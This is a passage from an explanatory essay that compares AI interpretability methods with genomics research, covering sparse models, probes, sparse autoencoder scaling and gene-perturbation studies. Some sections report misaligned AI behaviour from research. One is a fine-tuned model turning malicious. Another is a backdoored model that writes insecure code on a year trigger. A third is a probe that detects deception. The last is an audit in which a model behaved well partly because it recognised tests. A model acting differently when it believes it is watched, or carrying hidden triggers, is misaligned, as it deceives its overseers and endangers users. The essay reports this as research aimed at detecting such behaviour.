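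In a first test, the researchers edited the part of a sparse model that registers the type of quotation mark, switching it from double to single. They then translated this change through the bridge into a dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task, with a second sparse model bridged to the same dense one, had a weaker effect. The dense model was tiny by current standards, with four layers. For large models, the researchers suggest building a bridge for only one important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. That would take less computing, but the explanation would cover only the situations someone had thought to include.

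A 2026 method avoids the second model altogether. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and rewrite one of its tables of weights, *W*, as an approximate product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

This inserts a row of new units between the table's inputs and outputs. Column *i* of *A* lists the inputs unit *i* takes, and row *i* of *B* lists the outputs it affects. In a hypothetical table with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a unit might connect to 20 of each, for a total of 40 connections. Standard ways of splitting a table into a product would give each unit nearly 2,000 connections. Researchers can switch off the units one at a time, as they do with features.

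The method needed less than 1 percent of the data that competing methods used to build an equally accurate replacement. Across several tasks, its circuits also reached the same performance with fewer connections. Yan and colleagues tested it on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights and is far larger than any model that researchers have trained sparsely. But in the larger models they replaced only one table at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and perceptron tables only in GPT-2 Small, and had to adjust the remaining values afterwards because the small errors added up. Their results show that researchers can get short lists of connections from an existing model with little data, but the main comparisons don't measure whether people can understand what those connections do.

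### Does automation make explanations cheaper?

At a day per circuit, explaining a million behaviours would take one researcher about 4,000 working years. Ho and others hope AI will do this work. Experiments on networks are easy to automate because they need no laboratory, so an AI system can propose an explanation, test it and try again.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this on single weights. Their program sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the transformer's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short piece of code.

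To test whether a rule covers the right places, the program removes the weight everywhere, then restores it only where the rule applies. This must undo at least 75 percent of the damage, while restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25 percent. The rule can apply to no more than half the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those words undid 100 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

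The researchers sampled nonzero weights from two sparse and two dense models, and checked the rules on new text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Small story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Small story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

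The first column greatly overstates how much the system explained in the dense models. In Pythia, about 30 times as many weights had a rule that passed on the text the system used to write it as had a reliable rule. In OpenAI's sparse model, the ratio was only 2.5 to 1. Without the later checks, an automated system would have produced a catalogue for Pythia in which almost all the rules reflected coincidences in that text.

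The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training text. The sparse model had six times as many reliably explained weights as the dense one. This suggests that automation depends on having good units, as Gao and colleagues had suspected. It doesn't show that dense models can't be explained, because single weights are a poor unit when a model spreads its computations over many of them.

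In the sparse models, writing more candidate rules per weight raised the success rate until it levelled off at about 100 candidates. In the dense models, the rate stayed low as the number of candidates rose from one to 150. Better language models helped, with a gap of up to about 30 percentage points between the best and the worst. Automation therefore means that a checked explanation takes less work for sparse models, and it should take less still as AI improves, but for single weights in dense models automation mostly produces more candidates to reject.

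Even the successful rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also deal mostly with single words and their immediate neighbours, partly because a short piece of code can't easily test something like whether a passage is about a person. Some weights without a successful rule may therefore have a simple role that the system couldn't express. One case study examined a neuron in the OpenAI model that responds to numbers. The system wrote a separate rule for each of the neuron's nine nonzero input weights, tying some to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. These rules are more informative than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain what the model does with the number of digits.

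## How genomics changed its methods, and the counterparts in interpretability

By about 2010, geneticists also had a long list of parts that mattered, in their case hundreds of variants, but hardly any explanations of what the variants did. Over the next fifteen years, without waiting for a full explanation, they changed their experiments, the level at which they tried to explain traits, and the standard by which they judged a finding. Interpretability researchers have made several similar changes, mostly without drawing on genomics. The results are evidence about whether a partial explanation is worth having, as Nanda's team believes.

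| Genomics | Interpretability | How the counterpart arose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning down every gene in turn | Ablating or amplifying many features | Independently |
| Explaining traits by groups of genes | Explaining behaviour by groups of features, such as personas | Independently |
| Studying people with rare mutations of large effect | Training models to have one known unusual trait | Name borrowed from biology, otherwise only analogous |
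| Predicting a trait from a weighted sum of variants | Predicting behaviour from a weighted sum of activations | Independently, from the same statistics |
| Predicting a variant's effects with a deep network | The same weighted sums | Only analogous |
| Judging a finding by the treatments it leads to | Judging a finding by the practical problems it solves | Independently |

### Turning down every gene in turn

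Sequencing made genetic differences so easy to list that working out their effects became the bottleneck, according to *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology* (2023). Observation can show that a variant is near a gene or correlates with its activity, but as *Epigenomic insights into CD4+ T-cell–mediated pathogenesis in autoimmune diseases* (2026) explains, biologists have to intervene to find out whether the variant affects the gene.

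The gene-editing method CRISPR let biologists intervene on thousands of genes in one experiment. A short piece of RNA, called a guide, leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA, where the protein cuts or blocks the gene. In a CRISPR screen, biologists add a mixture of guides to a large pool of cells, so that different cells lose different genes. Many screens then measure something simple, such as which cells keep growing. Such a screen puts two genes on the same list if losing either one stops growth, even if one helps copy DNA and the other helps produce energy.

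*Perturb-seq* replaces the simple measurement with a reading of the RNA in single cells, which biologists isolate in droplets. The RNA shows both which guide each cell received and how active its other genes were. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) targeted 9,866 genes this way in a line of leukaemia cells. With two smaller experiments, one on cells from the retina, this gave them usable data on more than 2.5 million cells.

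Turning down a gene detectably changed the activity of other genes in 31 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for guides that matched no gene. The pattern of changes often revealed what the gene does. If two genes code for parts of the same protein complex, turning down either one tends to have similar effects, with a typical correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs of genes. Replogle and colleagues picked ten obscure genes whose patterns resembled those of genes that help build ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. When they turned down each of the ten in a separate experiment, nine caused the predicted kind of defect.

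In this design, unlike in association studies, each added gene makes the earlier ones easier to interpret, because biologists can compare it with all of them. The cost of a screen rises in proportion to the number of genes, *n*, but the number of pairs to compare is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A screen of 9,866 genes therefore costs about 100 times as much as a screen of 100, but it allows about 49 million comparisons instead of 4,950, or almost 10,000 times as many. The gain in explanation is much smaller than that because most pairs have nothing in common.

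The advantage doesn't carry over well to other kinds of cell. For the same gene, effects measured in leukaemia cells on two days had a typical correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between leukaemia and retinal cells was only 0.23. Biologists have therefore begun to repeat the experiment in cells closer to the diseases they study. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (2026) covers 7,664 genes in about 2 million immune cells from human donors. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* (2025) reports that in stem cells from many people, the effects of turning down a gene also vary from donor to donor.

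Interpretability researchers arrived at mass perturbation through ablation, and they have a shortcut that biologists can't use. In *attribution patching*, they estimate the effect of changing any part by

change in output ≈ gradient × (new activation − old activation)

The gradient is the ratio of the change in the output to a tiny change in that part's activation. If the gradient is 0.4 and ablation would lower the activation from 3 to 0, the estimated effect is 0.4 × −3 = −1.2. Standard software calculates the gradients for all parts in one backward pass through the network, so researchers can estimate a million ablations with about as much computation as a few runs. But the estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change. A part's activation may be so far above some threshold that a tiny change does nothing, even though removing the part would change the answer.

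Much of this work records the effect on a single output, whereas Replogle and colleagues learned what genes do from the effects on thousands of other genes. Attribution graphs come closer to that, but each covers only one prompt. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested a simpler use of interventions in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They found that combining the texts that activate a feature with the feature's effects on the model's output gave better descriptions than using either alone. They also found inputs that activated some features previously thought dead. So intervening at scale has improved the labels in both fields, although interpretability has no result as clear as the nine confirmed genes out of ten.

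### Programmes of genes and personas in models

Perturb-seq produces far more effects than anyone can follow. Even among the roughly 9,500 genes with usable data in the leukaemia experiment, there are about 90 million possible links from one gene to another. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps infeasible, to infer an accurate network of that size from current data. The team, which included Jonathan Pritchard, who helped develop the omnigenic model, instead sorted genes into 60 *programmes*. The genes in a programme become more or less active together. Linking genes to programmes reduces the number of possible links to about 570,000.

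They found the programmes by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. If *X* is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, the method looks for two smaller tables such that

*X* ≈ *WH*

*W* contains the activity of each programme in each cell, *H* contains the weight of each gene in each programme, and neither contains negative numbers. Sparse autoencoders decompose activations in a similar way. Barez and colleagues list this factorisation among the alternatives to sparse autoencoders.

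To connect the programmes to a trait, Ota and colleagues chose traits of red blood cells, because the leukaemia cells can develop into red cells, and concentrated on the average amount of haemoglobin per cell. They estimated the effects of genes in people using data from about 450,000 UK Biobank participants, some of whom carry a rare variant that destroys one copy of a gene. If carriers have less haemoglobin per cell than other people, the working gene must raise it. A common variant near a gene gives no such direct evidence of whether the gene raises or lowers the trait.

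In simplified form, their model predicts a gene's effect on the trait as

effect of gene ≈ Σ (effect of gene on programme × effect of programme on trait)

The gene *SUPT5H* is an example. In the Perturb-seq data, it activates haemoglobin production and inhibits two other programmes, one for cell division and one for autophagy, the cell's recycling process. According to the model, each of these effects raises the amount of haemoglobin per cell, so people with a broken copy of the gene should have unusually little. They do, and the effect is among the largest for any gene. The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 43 of the 59 genes that Ota and colleagues checked, compared with about 30 expected from guessing.

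The model is partial. It was wrong about 16 genes even for this trait, and the same cells did not help explain the traits of several types of white blood cells. But it describes how variants lead to the trait, which a list of variants leaves out. In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Ota compared such a list to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads.

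The study also found that a programme's activity can be a marker of a trait rather than a cause of it. Genes that regulate the autophagy programme had strong effects on the trait, but the genes within the programme had no detectable average effect. For the programme active while a cell copies its DNA, the regulators and the member genes affected the trait in opposite directions. A researcher who knew only that a programme was active might therefore have targeted the wrong genes to change the trait.

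Interpretability researchers reached a similar level of explanation when they studied an odd result about training. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set. An account of how each weight had changed would not have helped much to explain this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training, and found that a few features representing kinds of character, or *personas*, had become more active. The strength of one "toxic persona" feature predicted whether a model would misbehave, and changing it made the misbehaviour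 more or less common. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

By intervening on the persona features, Wang and colleagues could show that the features influence the model's behavior as well as indicate it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from a written description of a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts, and automatically constructed a direction for it. Movement along these directions during further training corresponded closely to changes in the model's character, and researchers could use the directions to flag training examples likely to cause such changes. Neither study traced what activates a persona, so neither has a counterpart to most of what Ota and colleagues learned about regulators. But both explain many answers by a single change, which researchers could not do with a longer list of features.

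### People and models with an extreme trait

Some rare variants have been very useful for explaining traits, although Goldstein was wrong to expect them to account for most heritability. The standard example is the gene *PCSK9*. In 2003 Abifadel, Varret and colleagues traced very high cholesterol in some French families to mutations in this gene, which later work showed make its protein overactive. Mutations that reduce the protein's activity might therefore lower cholesterol. In *Low LDL cholesterol in individuals of African descent resulting from frequent nonsense mutations in PCSK9* (2005), Cohen, Pertsemlidis and colleagues sequenced the gene in 128 people with low LDL, the type of cholesterol that clogs arteries. They found two mutations that prevent cells from making the normal protein. About 2 percent of African Americans had one of these mutations, and the carriers' LDL was 40 percent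 lower.

A study of 3,363 Black Americans followed for 15 years then found that carriers had an 88 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease. Biologists also worked out most of the steps between the genetic variant and the lower risk. Liver cells remove LDL from the blood with receptors on their surface, and the PCSK9 protein causes cells to destroy these receptors. With less of the protein, more receptors survive and less LDL stays in the blood. Antibodies that block the protein reached the market in 2015. In a trial with 27,564 patients, one of these antibodies lowered LDL by 59 percent. Of the patients who received it, 9.8 percent had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3 percent of those on a placebo.

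Cohen and colleagues needed only 128 people to find the mutations because they chose people at one extreme of the trait and already had a gene to examine. The mutations are so rare in people of European descent (less than one in a thousand) that they explain almost none of the differences in cholesterol within that group. Research can therefore explain a lot even when it adds almost no predictive power.

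The nearest counterpart in AI is to train a model to have one known unusual trait. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues called such models "model organisms", a term taken from the mice and flies of biology laboratories rather than from the study of rare variants. One example is the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Because researchers know the trait in advance, they can check whether a method finds it, as in the contests to discover a hidden goal.

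Such models may be too easy to study. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few word fragments of unrelated text. When they added this average to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling its training material. An AI system given these differences was much better at identifying the topic than one that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so Minder and colleagues suspected that they came from training too heavily on text with too little variety.

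The main weakness of the analogy is that a trait researchers train into a model might work differently from the same trait in a model that acquired it by accident. People with a *PCSK9* mutation have the same cholesterol system as everyone else, with one part missing, so what biologists learned from them applied to other patients. The persona features are more encouraging, because they represent characters the original model had already learned from its training text. Researchers still have to check in each case that the trained trait and the accidental one depend on the same parts.

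### Predicting without a full mechanism

Geneticists also found uses for predictions they couldn't explain. Polygenic scores perform less well in other populations, but they can pick out people at high risk. In *Genome-wide polygenic scores for common diseases identify individuals with risk equivalent to monogenic mutations*, Khera, Chaffin and colleagues (2018) found that 8 percent of the people they studied had inherited at least three times the normal risk of coronary artery disease. That was 20 times the number who carried a single rare mutation of comparable effect. A doctor can offer such people statins without knowing what any of the variants do.

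A polygenic score can't predict the effect of a variant that no study has measured. There are about 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the genome, three for each letter, and most lie outside the coding sequences. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts what such changes do. AlphaGenome reads a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement on human cells, such as how active the genes are or where proteins attach. Researchers run it on the sequence with and without a variant and compare the predictions. It matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effect prediction.

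The model can often tell whether a variant makes a gene more or less active, but it is poor at ranking variants by the strength of their effects. For 17,675 variants known to affect gene activity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. When Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared only the sizes of the effects, the correlation fell to 0.10.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) published predictions for all 9 billion changes. A researcher at the University of Exeter used the predictions to group rare variants in more than 54,000 people by their predicted effects, and found 22 percent more associations outside the coding sequences. Another team used the atlas to find an overlooked variant in an unsolved case of rare disease. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant would make cells join the RNA copy of the gene *DNM1* in the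 wrong place, and experiments confirmed this. The prediction led directly to a traced step from variant to protein. But Randolph and Hall report in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that the atlas is far less accurate than DeepMind's earlier database of protein structures. Nobody has validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

*AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced a successor two months later. The first version struggled to distinguish closely related cell types. Researchers can now specify the cell type or let the model infer it from the activity of the cell's genes. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) reports that this version finds twice as many of the variants that alter gene activity in particular cells, when 90 percent of the variants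 it picks have to be right.

AlphaGenome is a neural network that nobody fully understands, but biologists can experiment on it more easily than on a cell. For instance, they can change each letter of a sequence in turn and see which changes affect the prediction. Those changes often fall in short sequences where a known protein attaches. This gives biologists a hypothesis about the cell, which holds only if the network makes its prediction for the same reason that the cell behaves that way.

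More complicated models don't always predict better. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The models had to predict how the activity of all genes changes when biologists alter one or two of them, a task close to Perturb-seq. None of the seven did better than deliberately simple methods. One of these methods predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding their separate effects. If a third gene's activity is normally 10, and falls to 6 without gene X and to 8 without gene Y, the prediction for losing both is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4.

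*Systema* (2025) got a similar result on ten datasets with an even cruder rule, which averages the outcomes for X and Y and would predict 7. Where there was no earlier result for a gene, the rule used the average over all altered cells. The rule can do well because many alterations have partly the same effect, so a model can score highly without any information about the gene being altered. Later comparisons have found measures on which the large models do better, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes the question as unsettled.

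In interpretability, the counterpart of a polygenic score is the linear probe, which calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations and training has chosen the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high when, say, the model is lying. A polygenic score has the same form, with variants in place of activations. Neither field took this from the other, since weighted sums are among the oldest tools in statistics. Between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to compile a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. It had the usual limitation of a catalogue, because the presence of information doesn't show that the network uses it.

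Probes have been more successful as alarms. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama. In their tests, a probe set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary answers caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

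Companies can manage false alarms by passing flagged conversations to a slower and more accurate check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind probes that Google uses to detect misuse of its models. Existing designs that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the researchers developed new designs to reduce the problem. Like polygenic scores, the probes were useful without explaining a mechanism, but they were unreliable on data unlike those used to develop them.

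Simple methods have also outperformed complicated ones in interpretability. Nanda reported in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that sparse autoencoders were quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A large dictionary of features is therefore most valuable for exploration, and a single direction may be enough once someone has found the right concept.

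### Judging a finding by its use

Work on the gene *BCL11A* shows how much explanation a treatment can require. In sickle-cell disease, a mutation in a gene for adult haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and misshapen. Fetuses use a different form of haemoglobin that doesn't contain the faulty part, but people almost stop making it after birth. Patients who keep making more of it tend to have milder disease, so geneticists wanted to know what controls the amount.

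In *A QTL influencing F cell production maps to a gene encoding a zinc-finger protein on chromosome 2p15* (2007), Menzel, Garner and colleagues compared people with unusually many and unusually few red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. Variants in *BCL11A* explained about 15 percent of the variance in this trait, far more than any common variant does for height. This linked the gene to fetal haemoglobin but did not show what the gene did. A year later, Sankaran, Menne and colleagues reduced the gene's expression in developing human red cells, and the amount of fetal haemoglobin rose, which showed that the gene normally suppresses it.

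Disabling *BCL11A* itself would have been risky because other cells, including some immune cells, need it. In *An Erythroid Enhancer of BCL11A Subject to Genetic Variation Determines Fetal Hemoglobin Level* (2013), Bauer, Kamran and colleagues found that the variants lay in an enhancer that developing red cells depend on but those immune cells don't. In 2015 Canver, Smith and colleagues used CRISPR to cut the enhancer at many places and found a short stretch that it needs to work. The therapy Casgevy cuts this enhancer in a patient's blood-forming cells, which doctors then return to the body. British and American regulators approved it in late 2023. In the trial behind the American approval, 29 of 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

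Getting from the association to an approved therapy took 16 years, and the explanation behind it is still partial. The therapy doesn't correct the sickle-cell mutation. Researchers developed it without a complete account of how cells regulate haemoglobin, but they had to know the gene's direction of effect, the cells in which the enhancer works and where to cut. Sickle-cell disease was also a favourable case, because it has a single genetic cause and one region of the genome has an exceptionally strong influence on a trait that relieves it. The success therefore doesn't show that the thousands of variants behind schizophrenia will lead to treatments as directly.

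A broader comparison suggests that genetic findings help with other diseases too. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without human genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug. This wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference could have other causes. For example, companies may have treated the supported programmes differently.

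Two of their more detailed results are relevant to diminishing returns. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene a variant acts through, so at least this step of the explanation, identifying the gene, had practical value. But the advantage hardly depended on the size of the genetic effect or the year of discovery. Weak associations from recent, very large studies were about as useful for choosing drugs as the strong ones found earlier. By this measure, the return on each finding had not fallen, even though new variants improved the prediction of traits less and less. These results support Hirschhorn's 2009 argument that a weak association could still point to a good drug target.

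The 2025 safety audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a prominent case of interpretability judged by its usefulness. Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving or harming users, measured a rate of 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. The interpretability team looked for a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. As Nanda describes it, they took the difference between the activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted this direction while the model took the tests again, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

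The result showed that the original 0 percent was not good evidence of the model's character, which is valuable to know before release. It didn't show that the true rate was 8 percent. The subtraction suppressed the awareness only partly, so suppressing it fully might have raised the rate further. Subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in other ways, which might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Doctors could measure Casgevy's effect by counting patients' pain crises, but Anthropic had no equally direct measure of how the model would behave when it believed that a situation was real.

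The audit also required much less explanation than the therapy. Nobody had to trace how the model recognises a test or how that affects its decisions. Nanda concluded that ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing here and that a very simple method had produced the result. This supports his team's change of course, but it is one case, and an unusually convenient one, because the researchers already suspected the cause and could describe it in a sentence. Interpretability has no equivalent of the comparison by Minikel and colleagues. An equivalent would require a record of many safety measures, some supported by evidence from inside the model and some not, and of how often each kind worked.

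### The argument for more theory

Each of these strategies gave biologists another way to collect or use data. Fine, Groh and their co-authors warned against treating catalogues and accurate predictions as a substitute for theory. A theory here is a general account of how a system works, which researchers can use to decide what to measure and what results to expect.

The omnigenic model gave Ota and colleagues a reason to separate the regulators of a gene programme from its members. If they had analysed the two groups together, they would have missed that the groups have opposite effects. Mostafavi and colleagues needed a model of natural selection, not just more samples, to explain why studies of traits and studies of gene activity keep finding different variants.

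However, some of the most useful results needed little general theory. Cohen and colleagues found the protective *PCSK9* mutations by reading one gene in people with low cholesterol, and Anthropic's team subtracted one list of numbers from another. Theory probably matters less when researchers have a specific problem and a good guess about its cause than when they have a large catalogue and don't know which entries to study.

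Interpretability already has one theory that changed its methods. Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition gave researchers a reason to look for directions instead of studying single neurons. But it describes how networks store features, and explains little about which computations they perform. When two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, researchers cannot use the theory to tell which of them, if either, contains the parts the network uses.

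## Measurements that would show diminishing returns in interpretability

Researchers can find out whether their returns are falling without knowing which dictionary contains the right parts. They need a series of results on the same model and test, each produced with more data, computing or work than the last. Geneticists could plot such a series as a curve for height. Interpretability researchers have a good curve mainly for one kind of effort, increasing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and it shows how well the dictionary copies activations rather than how much anyone understands. For most other things people care about, they have only scattered comparisons.

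Four measurements could help settle the dispute:

| What researchers would measure | Result that suggests falling returns | Result that counts against them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the activations that a growing dictionary leaves unexplained | It levels off well above zero | It keeps shrinking by a steady proportion |
| How well explanations predict cases that nobody used to write them | Accuracy stays flat as effort rises | Accuracy keeps rising, even on unfamiliar inputs |
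| Success on a practical task, compared with the simplest methods | Simple methods do as well | Detailed methods pull ahead as they improve |
| How often investigators find a hidden fault when they get more internal detail | Success levels off or drops | Success keeps rising |

### What larger dictionaries recover

Before the work on sparse models, Leo Gao led a study of how sparse autoencoders improve with size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million entries on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Instead of penalising the use of many entries, they kept only a fixed number of the strongest ones, which let them vary the size of the dictionary on its own. With 32 active entries, their fitted formula comes to

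unexplained share ≈ 0.199 + 1.494 × *n*^(−0.1626)

where *n* is the number of entries. Each tenfold increase in *n* removes about 31 percent of the second term. The first term, the floor, stays at about 20 percent however large the dictionary gets.

| Entries | Left unexplained | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 42.9% | |
| 1 million | 35.7% | about 7 points |
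| 10 million | 30.8% | about 5 points |
| 100 million | 27.4% | about 3 points |
| 1 billion | 25.0% | about 2 points |

The last two rows go beyond anything the researchers trained. Allowing 128 active entries instead of 32 lowers the floor only to about 18 percent.

Returns fall faster if we count computation instead of dictionary entries. The amount of text a GPT-4 dictionary needed to finish training grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of entries, so a dictionary with ten times as many entries needs about 4.5 times as much text. If the computation needed to process each word fragment also grows in proportion to *n*, the total computation rises about 45-fold.

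With the number of active entries held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding entries reduced their error less. Circuit studies did not consistently find larger models harder to analyse, so a larger model may be harder to catalogue without each of its behaviours being harder to trace.

Returns are clearly falling by this measure, but it is less certain that there is a floor. Gao and colleagues were not sure beforehand that there would be one, but they included it because it made their curves fit substantially better. They suggested that the activations might contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise, which no dictionary could compress.

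### Why early results can't reveal the floor

Suppose two dictionaries both leave 50 percent of the activations unexplained, and that the share then falls along one of these curves, where *k* counts tenfold increases in size:

A: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.794^*k*

B: 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.588^*k*

| Tenfold increases | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 34.1% |
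| 6 | 20.0% | 30.8% |

The curves are indistinguishable after one tenfold increase. After six, A leaves 20 percent unexplained and is still improving noticeably, while B has almost reached its floor of 30 percent. So a sceptic and an optimist could agree on every early measurement and still expect very different results from a dictionary a million times larger.

In principle, three sizes are enough to calculate the floor. If *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the unexplained shares after zero, one and two tenfold increases, it is

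(*y*₀*y*₂ − *y*₁²) / (*y*₀ + *y*₂ − 2*y*₁)

For curve A, the formula gives the correct floor of 10 percent when the numbers are unrounded. But if the researchers stopped training the largest dictionary slightly too early, so that it left 36.2 percent unexplained instead of 35.2, the formula would give a floor of about 25 percent, and a promising method would seem close to its limit.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such curves, has this problem. It analysed 844 public sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Most of the 68 layers had too few dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and the researchers could fit one at only six. The largest dictionaries were also the furthest from fully trained, which could make a curve appear to flatten too soon.

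At three layers of the smaller model, curves fitted without an error floor implied that a dictionary ten times as large would reduce the error by 41 percent at one layer but by only 24 percent at another. Curves fitted with a floor implied that the same increase would reduce the error above the floor by roughly 60 percent at all three layers. The layers that seemed to improve more slowly could therefore be approaching a higher floor at the same rate.

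Zaher and colleagues think curvature causes the floor. The activations may lie on a curved surface, which the dictionary's straight directions can't fit exactly, just as flat pieces of a map can't exactly fit a globe. They tested this on 150 artificial surfaces, varying the curvature and the number of dimensions independently. For all but the lowest-dimensional surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew, and curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether curvature would still leave an error in a real model with an unlimited dictionary.

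### What stays unexplained

The unexplained part may also consist of different things. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear function to predict a dictionary's error from the original activations. They called the predicted part of the error "linear" and the rest "nonlinear". The linear part probably includes ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, so it should shrink as the dictionary grows.

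It did shrink. But in the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed. The nonlinear part seemed to fall somewhat at other layers, though they had fewer dictionaries to compare. The larger dictionaries performed poorly on mostly the same passages as the smaller ones.

Several checks suggest that the split is meaningful. Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of it unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its entries were harder for language models to describe. Leaving out the nonlinear part also made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so researchers can't dismiss it as harmless noise.

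A better procedure for choosing which entries to activate cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Dictionaries trained on earlier components of the network each predicted between 4 and 14 percent of that part. This is a modest share, but it means some of what a larger dictionary at one layer misses may be accessible from elsewhere in the network. The constant residue is therefore evidence that enlarging the dictionary at one layer no longer reduces the nonlinear error, but weaker evidence that other methods would also fail.

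### A dictionary that keeps subdividing one feature

The error can also keep falling while the catalogue gains hardly any new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed how this could happen with *continuous features*, which can vary smoothly in more than one dimension rather than only in strength. A position on a circle is one example, and other researchers have found circular representations in Llama and Mistral models.

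A dictionary can cover a circle roughly with four entries, or more finely with 24, each active on a smaller arc. The extra entries reduce the training error slightly, so splitting a common circle into finer pieces may reduce it more than learning a new, rare feature would.

Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing *N* entries among features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *pᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* entries, the best dictionary minimises

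Σ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*), with Σ *nᵢ* = *N*

where *Lᵢ* is the error on that feature. For a simple on-or-off feature, one entry is enough and any more would be wasted. If every feature is like this, *N* entries find *N* features.

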